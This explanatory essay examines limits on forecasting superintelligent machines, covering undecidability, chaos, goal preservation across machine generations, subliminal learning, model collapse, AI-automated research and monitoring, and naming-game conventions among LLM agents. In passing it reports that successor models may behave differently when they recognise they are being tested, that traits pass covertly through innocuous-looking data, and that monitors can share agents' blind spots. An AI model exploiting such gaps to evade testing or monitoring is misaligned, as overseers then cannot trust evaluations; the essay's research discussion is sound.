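No number of failures could prove that people will never learn something, because the next teacher might succeed, but a forecaster doesn't need proof. If biologists had tried for thirty years to learn the knowledge about proteins encoded in AlphaFold's successors, and had made no progress, it would be sensible to plan as if they wouldn't learn it in the next ten.

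## Whether logic and chaos limit prediction for every predictor

A chess beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, but another grandmaster can foresee some of them. Nobody can foresee how a fair die will land. Vinge thought superhuman minds would be unpredictable to us as a grandmaster is to a beginner. If part of the difficulty is more like predicting the die, superhuman minds will face it too and will be partly unpredictable even to one another.

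### One checker for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly determine, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Determining this is called the halting problem.

1. Suppose somebody writes a checker that always answers this question correctly.
2. A programmer can then write another program, Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's own code.
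3. If the checker's answer is "it will stop", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "it will run for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Either way the checker is wrong about Contrary, so nobody can write a checker that is always right.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends this result to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever launch a probe. To find out whether a program P stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs P in a simulation, where P can't launch anything, and then launches a probe if P stops. The new program would launch a probe exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

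The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that engineers can also build AI systems from parts whose behaviour they have already proved. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. If the network runs in a loop and its own output determines when to stop, as is often the case in AI agents, it may never finish. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps prevents this. If engineers also add a second program that checks every output and replaces the bad ones with a harmless one, all the outputs will pass the check, although somebody still has to define "bad" correctly.

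A real computer has finite memory, so without new input it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, and anyone who watched for long enough could tell which. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so watching is little help in practice.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem doesn't automatically apply to every trait we might care about, such as whether a machine is moral or safely contained. The theorem is about the results a program computes. It doesn't cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, which we can find out by running the program for that many steps.

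Fox also thinks that no machine will ever compute what a Turing machine can't. He relies on the widely held but unproven thesis that a Turing machine with enough time and memory can compute whatever any physical process can. If he is right, a superintelligence couldn't write the universal checker either, and it would face the same limit in predicting its own future. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no general method can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself.

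A forecaster rarely needs a method that works for every possible program. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of impossibility theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that the logical ones rule out 100 per cent guarantees. These theorems may place very little limit on a forecaster who needs only 95 per cent confidence about machines that exist.

### A question that every predictor gets wrong

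The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that doesn't depend on how computers work. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes a predictor by the question that it considers and the yes-or-no answer that it gives. Both are events in the universe that it makes predictions about, so we can ask the predictor about its own answer. Suppose we ask, "Will you answer no to this question?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because it didn't answer no. If it answers no, it is wrong again, because it did. If Y is the answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, a correct answer would have to satisfy

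Y = −Y

and neither value does.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) concluded that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", because such an intellect would be part of the universe it was predicting. The result holds even in a finite, clockwork universe with no chaos or quantum effects, and even for a predictor that could solve the halting problem. Combining many predictors under a supervisor would not help, because we could then ask about the whole team's answer.

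Wolpert also proved that two independent predictors can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. To be right, Bob must give the same answer as Alice, but Alice must give the opposite answer to Bob, so one of them will be wrong. Independent here means that the way we set up one predictor never restricts how we can set up the other. In any group of machines that are independent in this sense, at most one can be guaranteed to predict all the others correctly.

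These results show only that each predictor will fail to answer certain specially chosen questions with certainty. A bystander may be able to answer the same questions easily, and Bob might still be able to predict how much energy Alice will use next year.

### Opponents who learn about each other

A similar problem can arise in an ordinary contest. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers two players, A and B, who each show one side of a penny every day. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, and both know this. Each can then correctly predict the probability of the other's next choice, but not the choice itself.

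Foster and Young then replaced the dollar with different prizes. A wins an ice cream if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails, while B can win a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes. Suppose A expects B to show tails. A is perfectly rational, so A will certainly show tails too. If B is a good predictor, B will foresee this and show heads, so A's prediction will be wrong.

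Both players could predict well only if at least one of them chose at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If B thought that A would show heads with a probability of 0.127, for example, B's payoffs for the four possible outcomes would have to make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. If those payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero.

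In this version the players think only about today's game, but Foster and Young proved a theorem that also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is roughly the other's loss, and in which good play requires both to choose unpredictably among all their possible actions. The players must be perfectly rational, slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, and able to learn only by watching what the other does. It is then virtually certain that at least one of them will never learn to predict the other, meaning that the average error won't shrink to zero however long they play. Foster and Young state this more modestly in the published abstract than in an earlier draft, writing that the predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which might be a small fraction.

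These players are already perfectly rational, so more intelligence wouldn't help them, but changing the conditions might. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that players learn to predict each other if each begins by giving at least a tiny probability to the strategy the other is really using. Foster and Young accept this, but think such beliefs are hard to obtain in practice. Machines might also be able to read each other's code, and then they wouldn't have to learn from actions alone. And if the players want to coordinate, like two drivers choosing a side of the road, a correct prediction gives neither a reason to change their choice.

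Someone watching the game may predict it better than the players can. Foster and Young note that the proportion of heads can settle down in the long run even though the players never learn to predict each other day to day.

### What nobody has discovered yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge makes history unpredictable. In a 1957 preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he claimed to have proved this "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has three steps.

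1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we can't predict the future course of history.

Popper's reason for the second step is that we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Someone who had predicted the theory of relativity in full detail in 1890 would have discovered it in 1890.

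However, we can often predict that people will discover something without discovering it ourselves. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they didn't know the human genetic sequence, but they expected to read it within about fifteen years, and they took thirteen. The conclusion is also too broad, because new knowledge doesn't affect everything. In 1800 anyone could have correctly predicted that everybody then alive would be dead by 1950, whatever doctors discovered in the meantime.

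Popper's argument applies to every society that makes discoveries, including Britain in 1800. It would also apply to a society of superintelligences, since they couldn't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. A singularity would make the problem worse, because forecasts would go out of date much sooner. If machines made discoveries a hundred times as fast as people do, they would make thirty years' worth in less than four months.

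A singularity would also leave us ignorant of things that machines already know. A forecaster in 1890 could, in principle, have found out anything that anyone knew at the time. But if superhuman machines knew things that people couldn't learn, a human forecaster would have to treat this knowledge as if nobody had discovered it yet.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

We may be unable to predict the future even when we know all the rules and nobody discovers anything new. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that they soon ruin a forecast. Heninger (2023) calculated how this happens in a simplified game of pinball, where a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius of 2 centimetres, with gaps of 5 centimetres between them.

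Heninger imagined two balls that approach a disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they have crossed to the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

2L / R = (2 × 5) / 2 = 5

where L is the width of the gap and R is the radius of a disc. The same happens at every bounce, so after N bounces an initial error has grown at least 5ᴺ times. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

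Heninger argues that nobody can place or measure the ball more precisely than this, partly because of quantum uncertainty, so the limit of 12 bounces applies to every intelligence. The exact number depends only weakly on this assumption, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision. A machine that could place the ball a million times more precisely would gain fewer than nine bounces. A person who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre will lose track of it after about four. A superintelligence with excellent instruments would therefore predict only a few more bounces than we can.

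Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that a mind that drew perfect conclusions from its evidence, as fast as its hardware allowed, could improve its predictions only by getting better hardware or better evidence, and it couldn't get either just by thinking. He took this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. But the machines might be able to build faster computers and better instruments for themselves.

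Chaos also matters less to an agent that can avoid it. Heninger observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on the flippers and aiming for ramps that reliably return it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson apply the argument about chaos to superintelligence in general. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that a capable AI would make plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

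Powerful machines might also suppress chaotic disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature when the weather changes. That would support Bostrom's argument that an agent's surroundings become easier to predict as the agent gets more powerful.

### Weather and climate

The weather is chaotic, and *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit for predicting it at two weeks. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 14 January 2040. But we can be almost sure that London will be colder that January than the following July, because the northern half of the Earth tilts away from the Sun in January, and no small disturbance in the air will change that. Climate is the average pattern of the weather over many years, and we can predict much about it without following each storm.

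The same is true of Heninger's pinball. If we released thousands of balls from random points around the middle of the triangle, we couldn't say where any one ball would go, but about a third would leave through each gap. Similarly, someone might forecast how much energy a million machines will use without knowing what any one machine will do.

Averages are predictable only if individual accidents roughly cancel out, and they may not if machines copy one another. Suppose two machines use different conventions, and each new machine adopts the convention of an existing machine that it picks at random. By the time there are 1,000 machines, the proportions will hardly be changing. But at the start, every split from 1 against 999 to 999 against 1 is equally likely. If the choices really are random, a superintelligence that knew the copying rule could predict the split no better than we could.

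### Forecasts that their subjects hear

People and machines, unlike storms, can react to predictions about themselves. Some writers have concluded that a prediction can never account for its own effect on the person who hears it. Wolpert replies that engineers already have methods to account for this effect.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of drivers would take a certain bridge if they heard no forecast, but a forecast of heavy traffic puts some of them off. If the radio announces that a share p of the drivers will take the bridge, the share who actually do is

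0.8 − 0.6p

Announcing that 80 per cent of drivers will take the bridge would make the forecast false, because only 32 per cent would then take it. A forecast of 50 per cent would come true. If the drivers' response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will always come true.

It is different if a single agent wants to prove the forecaster wrong. If the forecaster announces whether the agent will turn left or right, and the agent always turns the other way, the announcement cannot come true. The program Contrary defeats the checker in the same way.

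An agent will defeat a prediction about itself only if it learns of the prediction in time, can act differently, and would rather defeat the prediction than do what it had planned. A machine that needs electricity would have to risk running out to refute a forecast that it will seek some. It couldn't refute a forecast that its probes will travel slower than light. But an enemy that learned we were expecting an attack in the north might well attack in the south.

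A forecaster can often avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret. Contrary can defeat the checker only because it can run the checker itself. Likewise, an agent can reliably defeat a secret forecast only if it can reproduce the forecaster's reasoning. A mouse can't do this to a person, and a person probably couldn't do it to a superintelligence. But secrecy might not work against a superintelligence, which could perhaps use a person's habits and information to work out what that person would predict.

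### What depends on the gap in intelligence

Even if all minds were equally intelligent, nobody could write the universal checker, know a discovery before it was made, or predict the path of Heninger's pinball for long, and rational opponents could still fail to learn to predict each other. These limits would apply both before and after a singularity, so they don't support Vinge's view that it would make the future unpredictable in a new way.

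His view has to rely on the difficulties that grow as the machines get further ahead of us. We would be less able to find their best moves, which is the difficulty Yampolskiy's proof describes. They would also know more things that we didn't, and we would find it harder to keep our forecasts secret from them.

None of this prevents us from forecasting that a machine civilisation will use energy or that its messages won't travel faster than light. We can make these forecasts without knowing the machines' plans or discoveries, or tracking any one machine. Large-scale forecasts are less reliable when they depend on a single event. For example, if an accident decided a war between equally strong machines, the winners' goals might shape the civilisation for millions of years, and nobody could have predicted those goals by averaging over many machines.

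## Whether purposes survive when machines build machines

The outcome of a war between machines would matter for millions of years only if the winners' descendants kept the winners' purposes. A forecast based on the people who made the first machines also depends on how far later machines keep those people's purposes. The first machines learn from human writing, but later ones may learn mostly from other machines and may also be designed by them.

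### Why a builder would want heirs that share its aims

Omohundro claimed that agents protect their goals. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that it would resist any attempt to make it care about draughts as well, because it would judge the change by its current goal, and the change would lead it to play less chess.

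The same reasoning applies when the robot builds a successor. Suppose one design would play 1,000 games of chess a day, and another would play 600 games of chess and 5,000 of draughts. The robot will choose the first, since draughts are worth nothing to it. But the successor doesn't need to like chess. If a machine that wanted only money would play 2,000 games of chess a day for wages, the robot should prefer that machine as long as somebody pays the wages. A shared goal is usually safer, because the successor will meet situations that its builder didn't foresee.

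Omohundro thought machines might change their goals in rare cases. A very poor machine might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and one that had lost a war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Such cases might be common in a crowded civilisation, though, and Hanson expected life at the frontier of colonisation to be poor and hard. The machines described by Miller and colleagues, which change their goals to bargain better, would add further cases.

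The argument also applies only to builders that care what happens after they finish. A program that designs chips on request may have no preference about what later chips do. A builder that does care can still fail to pass on its purposes, just as parents who want their children to keep their religion often fail.

### Ninety-nine per cent, a hundred times over

Suppose each generation of machines keeps 99 per cent of some trait, such as the rules its makers wanted it to follow, and loses the rest at random. After n generations, the remaining share is 0.99ⁿ.

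| Generations | Share left if each keeps 99% | Share left if each keeps 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If machines designed a new generation every month, 100 generations would take a little over eight years.

A machine that copies itself needn't lose its purposes, because computers can copy a file exactly and check the copy. Losses occur when a builder makes something new and has to give it the old purposes by an indirect method, such as training. Error correction can then help a great deal. Suppose a builder passes on a rule in three separate versions, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and the successor follows the majority. At least two versions will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, so the rule has about a 97 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations intact. This works only if the errors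 are independent, because a single flaw in the training method could spoil all three versions.

Errors also accumulate faster when they point in the same direction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which a model's settings shift a little each time, and finds that bias speeds up the decline. In the simplest random walk, 100 steps of equal size take the walker about ten steps from the start, because most of them cancel out. If every step goes the same way, the walker ends up 100 steps away.

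Competition can preserve a trait or remove it. Suppose one machine in a hundred fails to inherit honesty from its builder. If honest machines make 10 per cent more copies than dishonest ones, perhaps because others prefer to trade with them, the honest share of the population will settle at about 89 per cent. If they make 5 per cent fewer, only about 1 per cent of the population will be honest after 100 generations. A trait that survives because it helps machines make more copies might well appear in an alien lineage too, so we would learn little about the makers from finding it.

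Purposes can also change without any error when a successor has better concepts. Imagine a machine whose goal is to protect fish, and a successor that classifies animals by ancestry. Lungfish are more closely related to people than to trout, so any group based on ancestry that includes both lungfish and trout also includes people. The successor can protect people as well, stop protecting lungfish, or keep a category that it considers unscientific. The original goal doesn't determine which it should do, because the first machine never had to choose. The machine for turning the heavenly spheres, mentioned earlier, is a more extreme case.

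### A successor too clever to check

A builder that wants to pass on its aims has to judge whether a successor will pursue them. It can't work out everything a more capable machine will do (Vinge's principle), so it must trust the successor on general grounds, such as the rule the successor uses to choose its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a formal version of this problem in 2013. They looked for an agent that would approve a successor with the same design, which would approve another in turn. They called this tiling because the design repeats like the tiles on a floor.

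In the simplest case, the builder acts only if it can prove, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T, that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a successor that uses T in the same way, and tries to reason as follows.

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action that the successor takes will achieve the goal.

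The builder can establish the first step by examining the successor's program. The builder would have to prove the second step in T, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. Take P to be "2 + 2 = 5". If T could prove that any proof it gave of this statement would be correct, it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent T can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement.

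The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L, which amounts to "if T can prove L, then P". It assumes that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true". The rest of the argument can be carried out within T. If T can prove L, then T can also prove that it proves L, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the assumption, P is then true. So if T can prove L, then P, which is what L states. T has therefore proved L. T can also prove that it proves L, so P follows.

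The builder could still check any particular proof, but it would need to know which action the successor would take, and it often won't know this. The LessWrong page *Tiling agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this is to give the builder a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. The builder can then fully trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can fully trust only a machine with a system weaker than T. If the first machine starts with 100 such axioms, each guaranteeing the system below it, each generation will have one fewer, and the hundredth descendant will have none, though its goal may be unchanged.

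Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who reviewed this work in 2015, accepted that real machines probably wouldn't rely entirely on proofs. They studied proofs because these were the best formal model they had of reasoning about a successor without knowing its actions in detail. Reasoning with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this, though he didn't show that such agents would tile. They sketch the first steps towards such a result for agents that maximise expected utility, including some that choose a policy in advance for everything they might observe.

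It is also unclear how much of the problem a real lineage of machines would need to solve. A reader commenting on *Seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling research, preferred to assume that some upper level of the learning method stays fixed while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. This should make it easier to show that the system will keep desirable properties, but the assumption fails if the machines eventually redesign that level too.

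People judge new AI models largely by testing them, and a machine builder could do the same. If a successor passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, the builder can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than one such test in a thousand. But that confidence does not extend to situations unlike the tests, and a successor may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

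### Traits hidden in numbers

Builders may also pass on traits they never chose to pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In one example, they told a "teacher" language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed answers containing anything except numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of its answers, up from about 12 per cent before the training.

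The effect appeared when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones, and generally did not appear when the base models were different. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same settings and the teacher's are then changed slightly, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student's settings away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The same outputs needn't have this effect on a student that starts from different settings.

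Later research suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used small models that anyone can download and trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. LoRA trains a model with relatively little computation by leaving its original settings alone and learning a limited correction to them. The students picked up a preference only when the correction was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model.

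The instructions that came before each conversation also mattered a great deal. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained student models under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested under the same instruction, the students mentioned wolves in up to 98 per cent of their answers, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. When the instruction named Qwen, the model's real identity, the same students mentioned wolves in about 1 per cent of their answers.

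OpenAI doesn't reveal how it trains models for outside customers, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation covers Cloud's strongest results, which came from OpenAI's models. Both studies support the limited conclusion that a machine can inherit a trait from another through data that look irrelevant to anyone who inspects them, but mostly when the two are closely related and the training is suitable. Removing every mention of owls from the data would not have removed the preference for them.

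### Chains of models

A single step from teacher to student doesn't show what happens over many generations, so Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built longer chains in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave the first model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for people, and trained each later model on text that the previous model had written. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

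The trait usually stayed the same or faded. With enough training data, one trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. When the models learned from documents, the trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs. Such growth was also easy to disrupt. Superstitious optimism grew in a chain that began with 24 examples of it, but almost vanished by the sixth round when the chain began with 26. When the trait grew, the models usually became less coherent, and one ended up answering mostly with lucky emojis.

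Each round in these chains started again from the original model, so only the text carried the trait forward. A real lineage might not restart this way. When Roe and colleagues kept training the latest model, rewarding answers like its own recent ones over answers like the original model's, traits reliably grew. The growth mostly disappeared when they used the same rewards but restarted from the original model each round.

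Ordinary training of this kind, in which a model learns to prefer some answers to others, may have much less effect. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as abortion. The models acquired these positions earlier, when they learned to imitate example answers, and training on widely used preference datasets hardly changed them. The two findings are compatible, because those datasets didn't systematically reward a model for becoming more like itself.

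In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models each revised their own standing instructions, tested the new version in conversations and left a message for the next version of themselves. Across 54 runs, the instructions kept a shared core of values, such as honesty, clarity and curiosity. In one run these values lasted for more than 100 revisions, although the wording changed repeatedly. This is encouraging evidence for continuity, but it covers what the models wrote, not how they behaved. The underlying model also stayed the same throughout each run, so it could have supplied the same values each time even if the instructions had carried nothing forward.

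Whoever selects the training material for each generation of models can push the whole chain in one direction, even to an extreme that nobody wanted. Suppose half of a model's replies are warm and half are cool, and people who compare a warm reply with a cool one choose the warm one 60 per cent of the time. If each new model learns from the chosen replies, warm replies will make up 55 per cent of the total after one round and nearly 99 per cent after 20.

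*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when two parties select a model's outputs. The model's owner filters them first, and the public then decides which of the remaining ones to share. Depending on how far their preferences agree, the process can end in uniformity, in a compromise on outputs that both like, or with one side refining what the other has allowed. The paper proves that no process of this kind can at once preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of its starting point. A forecaster might therefore need to know how a lineage began as well as who has been choosing since.

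### When the originals disappear

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the loss of information between generations famous under the name model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes how models trained on text from earlier models gradually lose information about the real data. Rare things are especially likely to be lost. If a word appears on average once in every 1,000 words of a model's output, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A successor trained only on a sample without the word will never learn it, and neither will any machine that learns only from that successor.

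Researchers soon found that collapse depended on discarding the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models did not collapse when they trained on a growing collection of real and artificial data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, a lineage of models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided each generation produces enough new data. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) found that collapse in a network of models depends on whether contamination from unstable sources can reach a model. A model that learns entirely from artificial data can avoid collapse if its teacher is stable.

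Some of the disagreement was about words. *Position* (2025), which examined 28 prominent papers, counted at least eight definitions of model collapse.

This research supports the view that human purposes would persist in a line of machines that people started, because machines can store human writing almost indefinitely and go back to it. However, a machine could know those purposes perfectly and still not adopt them, just as scholars can read the lists of offerings in Linear B without making offerings to the gods named there.

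### How far machines build machines now

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published measurements of its progress towards automating AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic found no area where Claude works fully autonomously.

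All these figures are Anthropic's own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether such help already makes AI progress speed up without any growth in people or computing power. In their model, this happens if the following product is greater than 1:

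(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of research advances on AI)

They put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must be above 0.15 for the product of the three to reach the threshold of 1. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, would therefore have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, which gives a product of about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become roughly nine times as productive.

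Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own estimates. They also call their calculation very rough and think the effect is growing. OpenAI, for example, reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own programming had risen a hundredfold in six months, though this figure is also self-reported. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, an outside assessment, similarly finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but much less understanding of how far it will speed up AI development.

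People can still correct each generation of models, but machines already do most of the checking at Anthropic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of past work each week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. If the monitors had the same blind spots as the agents, both could miss the same mistakes.

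## What present groups of AI agents show about machine culture

AI agents on the same platform may read each other's output, so a habit could spread among them without anyone training a successor model. Large groups of agents already exist, so researchers can check whether they form customs and whether people can predict those customs.

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that individuals acquire from one another and that can affect how they behave. It argues that culture evolves, much as species do, through variation, transmission and selection. For example, people greet each other in different ways (variation), learn greetings from other people (transmission), and adopt some greetings more than others (selection). The paper uses "machine culture" for any culture that machines generate or mediate. Its four main examples all involve people,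 so they leave open whether machines develop customs among themselves.

### Variation, transmission and selection

Machines can add variation. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Professionals later played new moves too, some of which differed from AlphaGo's. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and, like AlphaZero in chess, rediscovered human ideas without seeing any human games. This rediscovery is encouraging for forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about conventions such as greetings, because no greeting is better than another in the way that the rules of Go make some moves better than others, whoever plays them.

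Transmission from machines to people has been less reliable. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes a 2022 experiment in which people copied an AI's better but unintuitive solutions, but later learners did not adopt them. Brinkmann (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, argues that a machine's discovery will last only if people can easily learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. The strategy for collecting points, which most groups kept for four generations, met those conditions. Even so, Brinkmann and colleagues describe games as a rare case in which machine discoveries have changed how people solve problems.

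Machines learning from machines would face different limits than people do. According to the 2023 paper, people have to compress what they pass on into short rules because they can't remember long lists, and machines have less need to. Suppose a city has 10,000 road junctions. Human drivers need a few rules that work at every junction, but machines could agree on a separate rule for each one. A person could understand any one of these rules but might be unable to learn all 10,000.

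So far, people do much of the selecting by rewarding some of a model's answers over others and choosing which models to use. In some groups, though, agents also respond to what other agents do.

### A naming game between copies

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models would form a convention that nobody had given them. Each group usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. A program repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its own last five encounters, but it wasn't told about a wider group or offered any reward for agreement across it.

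Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so each loses 35 points on average. Once everybody uses the same letter, each gains 100 points every time. The groups settled on a shared letter with all four models the researchers tried, and with three of them they had done so by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed, and so did groups that could choose any of the 26 letters.

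A forecaster could have predicted this much from an existing mathematical model of the naming game, without studying language models. In that simple model, agents collect the words they hear, and when two of them succeed with a word, the two drop all their other words. This also leads to universal agreement, and the model's curve closely resembles those of the language models. However, it gives every letter the same chance of winning, while the groups of language models favoured some letters over others.

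To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. They asked agents with empty memories to choose between them thousands of times, and ran 40 groups with each model. They also measured how many agents had to use the other letter every time to overturn a custom the rest had settled on.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn Q |
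|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Chance could explain how far each first-choice figure differs from an even split. Llama 3 agents first chose M slightly less often than Q, yet all their groups ended up using M.

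The preference appears only after agents have had some experience. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always keeps a letter that has just worked and nearly always changes one that has just failed, but after two failures it favours M. If it played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, it chooses M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, an unbiased agent would choose Q equally often, but this one does so only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, its chance of choosing M on the third turn is 56 per cent. Other agents then meet M more often, which makes M more likely to succeed, and the group moves towards M.

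The effect varies in strength. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as Claude's 26 to 14 about one time in twelve, so that result may be chance. When Llama 3 groups had to choose between F and J, 24 of 40 chose F, and a fair coin would split at least that unevenly even more often.

### Predicting the group from one agent

How well one agent's behaviour predicts the group's depends on how the forecaster examines that agent. Sometimes its first choice is enough. When agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and groups settled on A. But when the options were Q and M, an agent's first choice did not help predict which letter the group would settle on.

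The forecaster could instead give one agent each possible memory in turn and record what it does next. This is manageable with two letters and five remembered encounters, which allow 1,024 full memories, but ten letters allow ten billion. The forecaster would also need to know how often each memory arises in a real group. Ashery and colleagues show that a forecaster who treats all memories as equally likely early in a Llama 3.1 game would wrongly predict that the group will settle on Q. A single copy can therefore reveal all the agents' dispositions, but to predict what happens when the copies meet, the forecaster in practice has to run the group or simulate it.

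An arbitrary convention can be predictable if the forecaster can experiment on the agents that will adopt it. The agents were trying to score points, and M and Q score equally well, so their aim gives no reason to expect either. But someone who had watched ten Llama 3 groups choose M could confidently have predicted that the eleventh would too.

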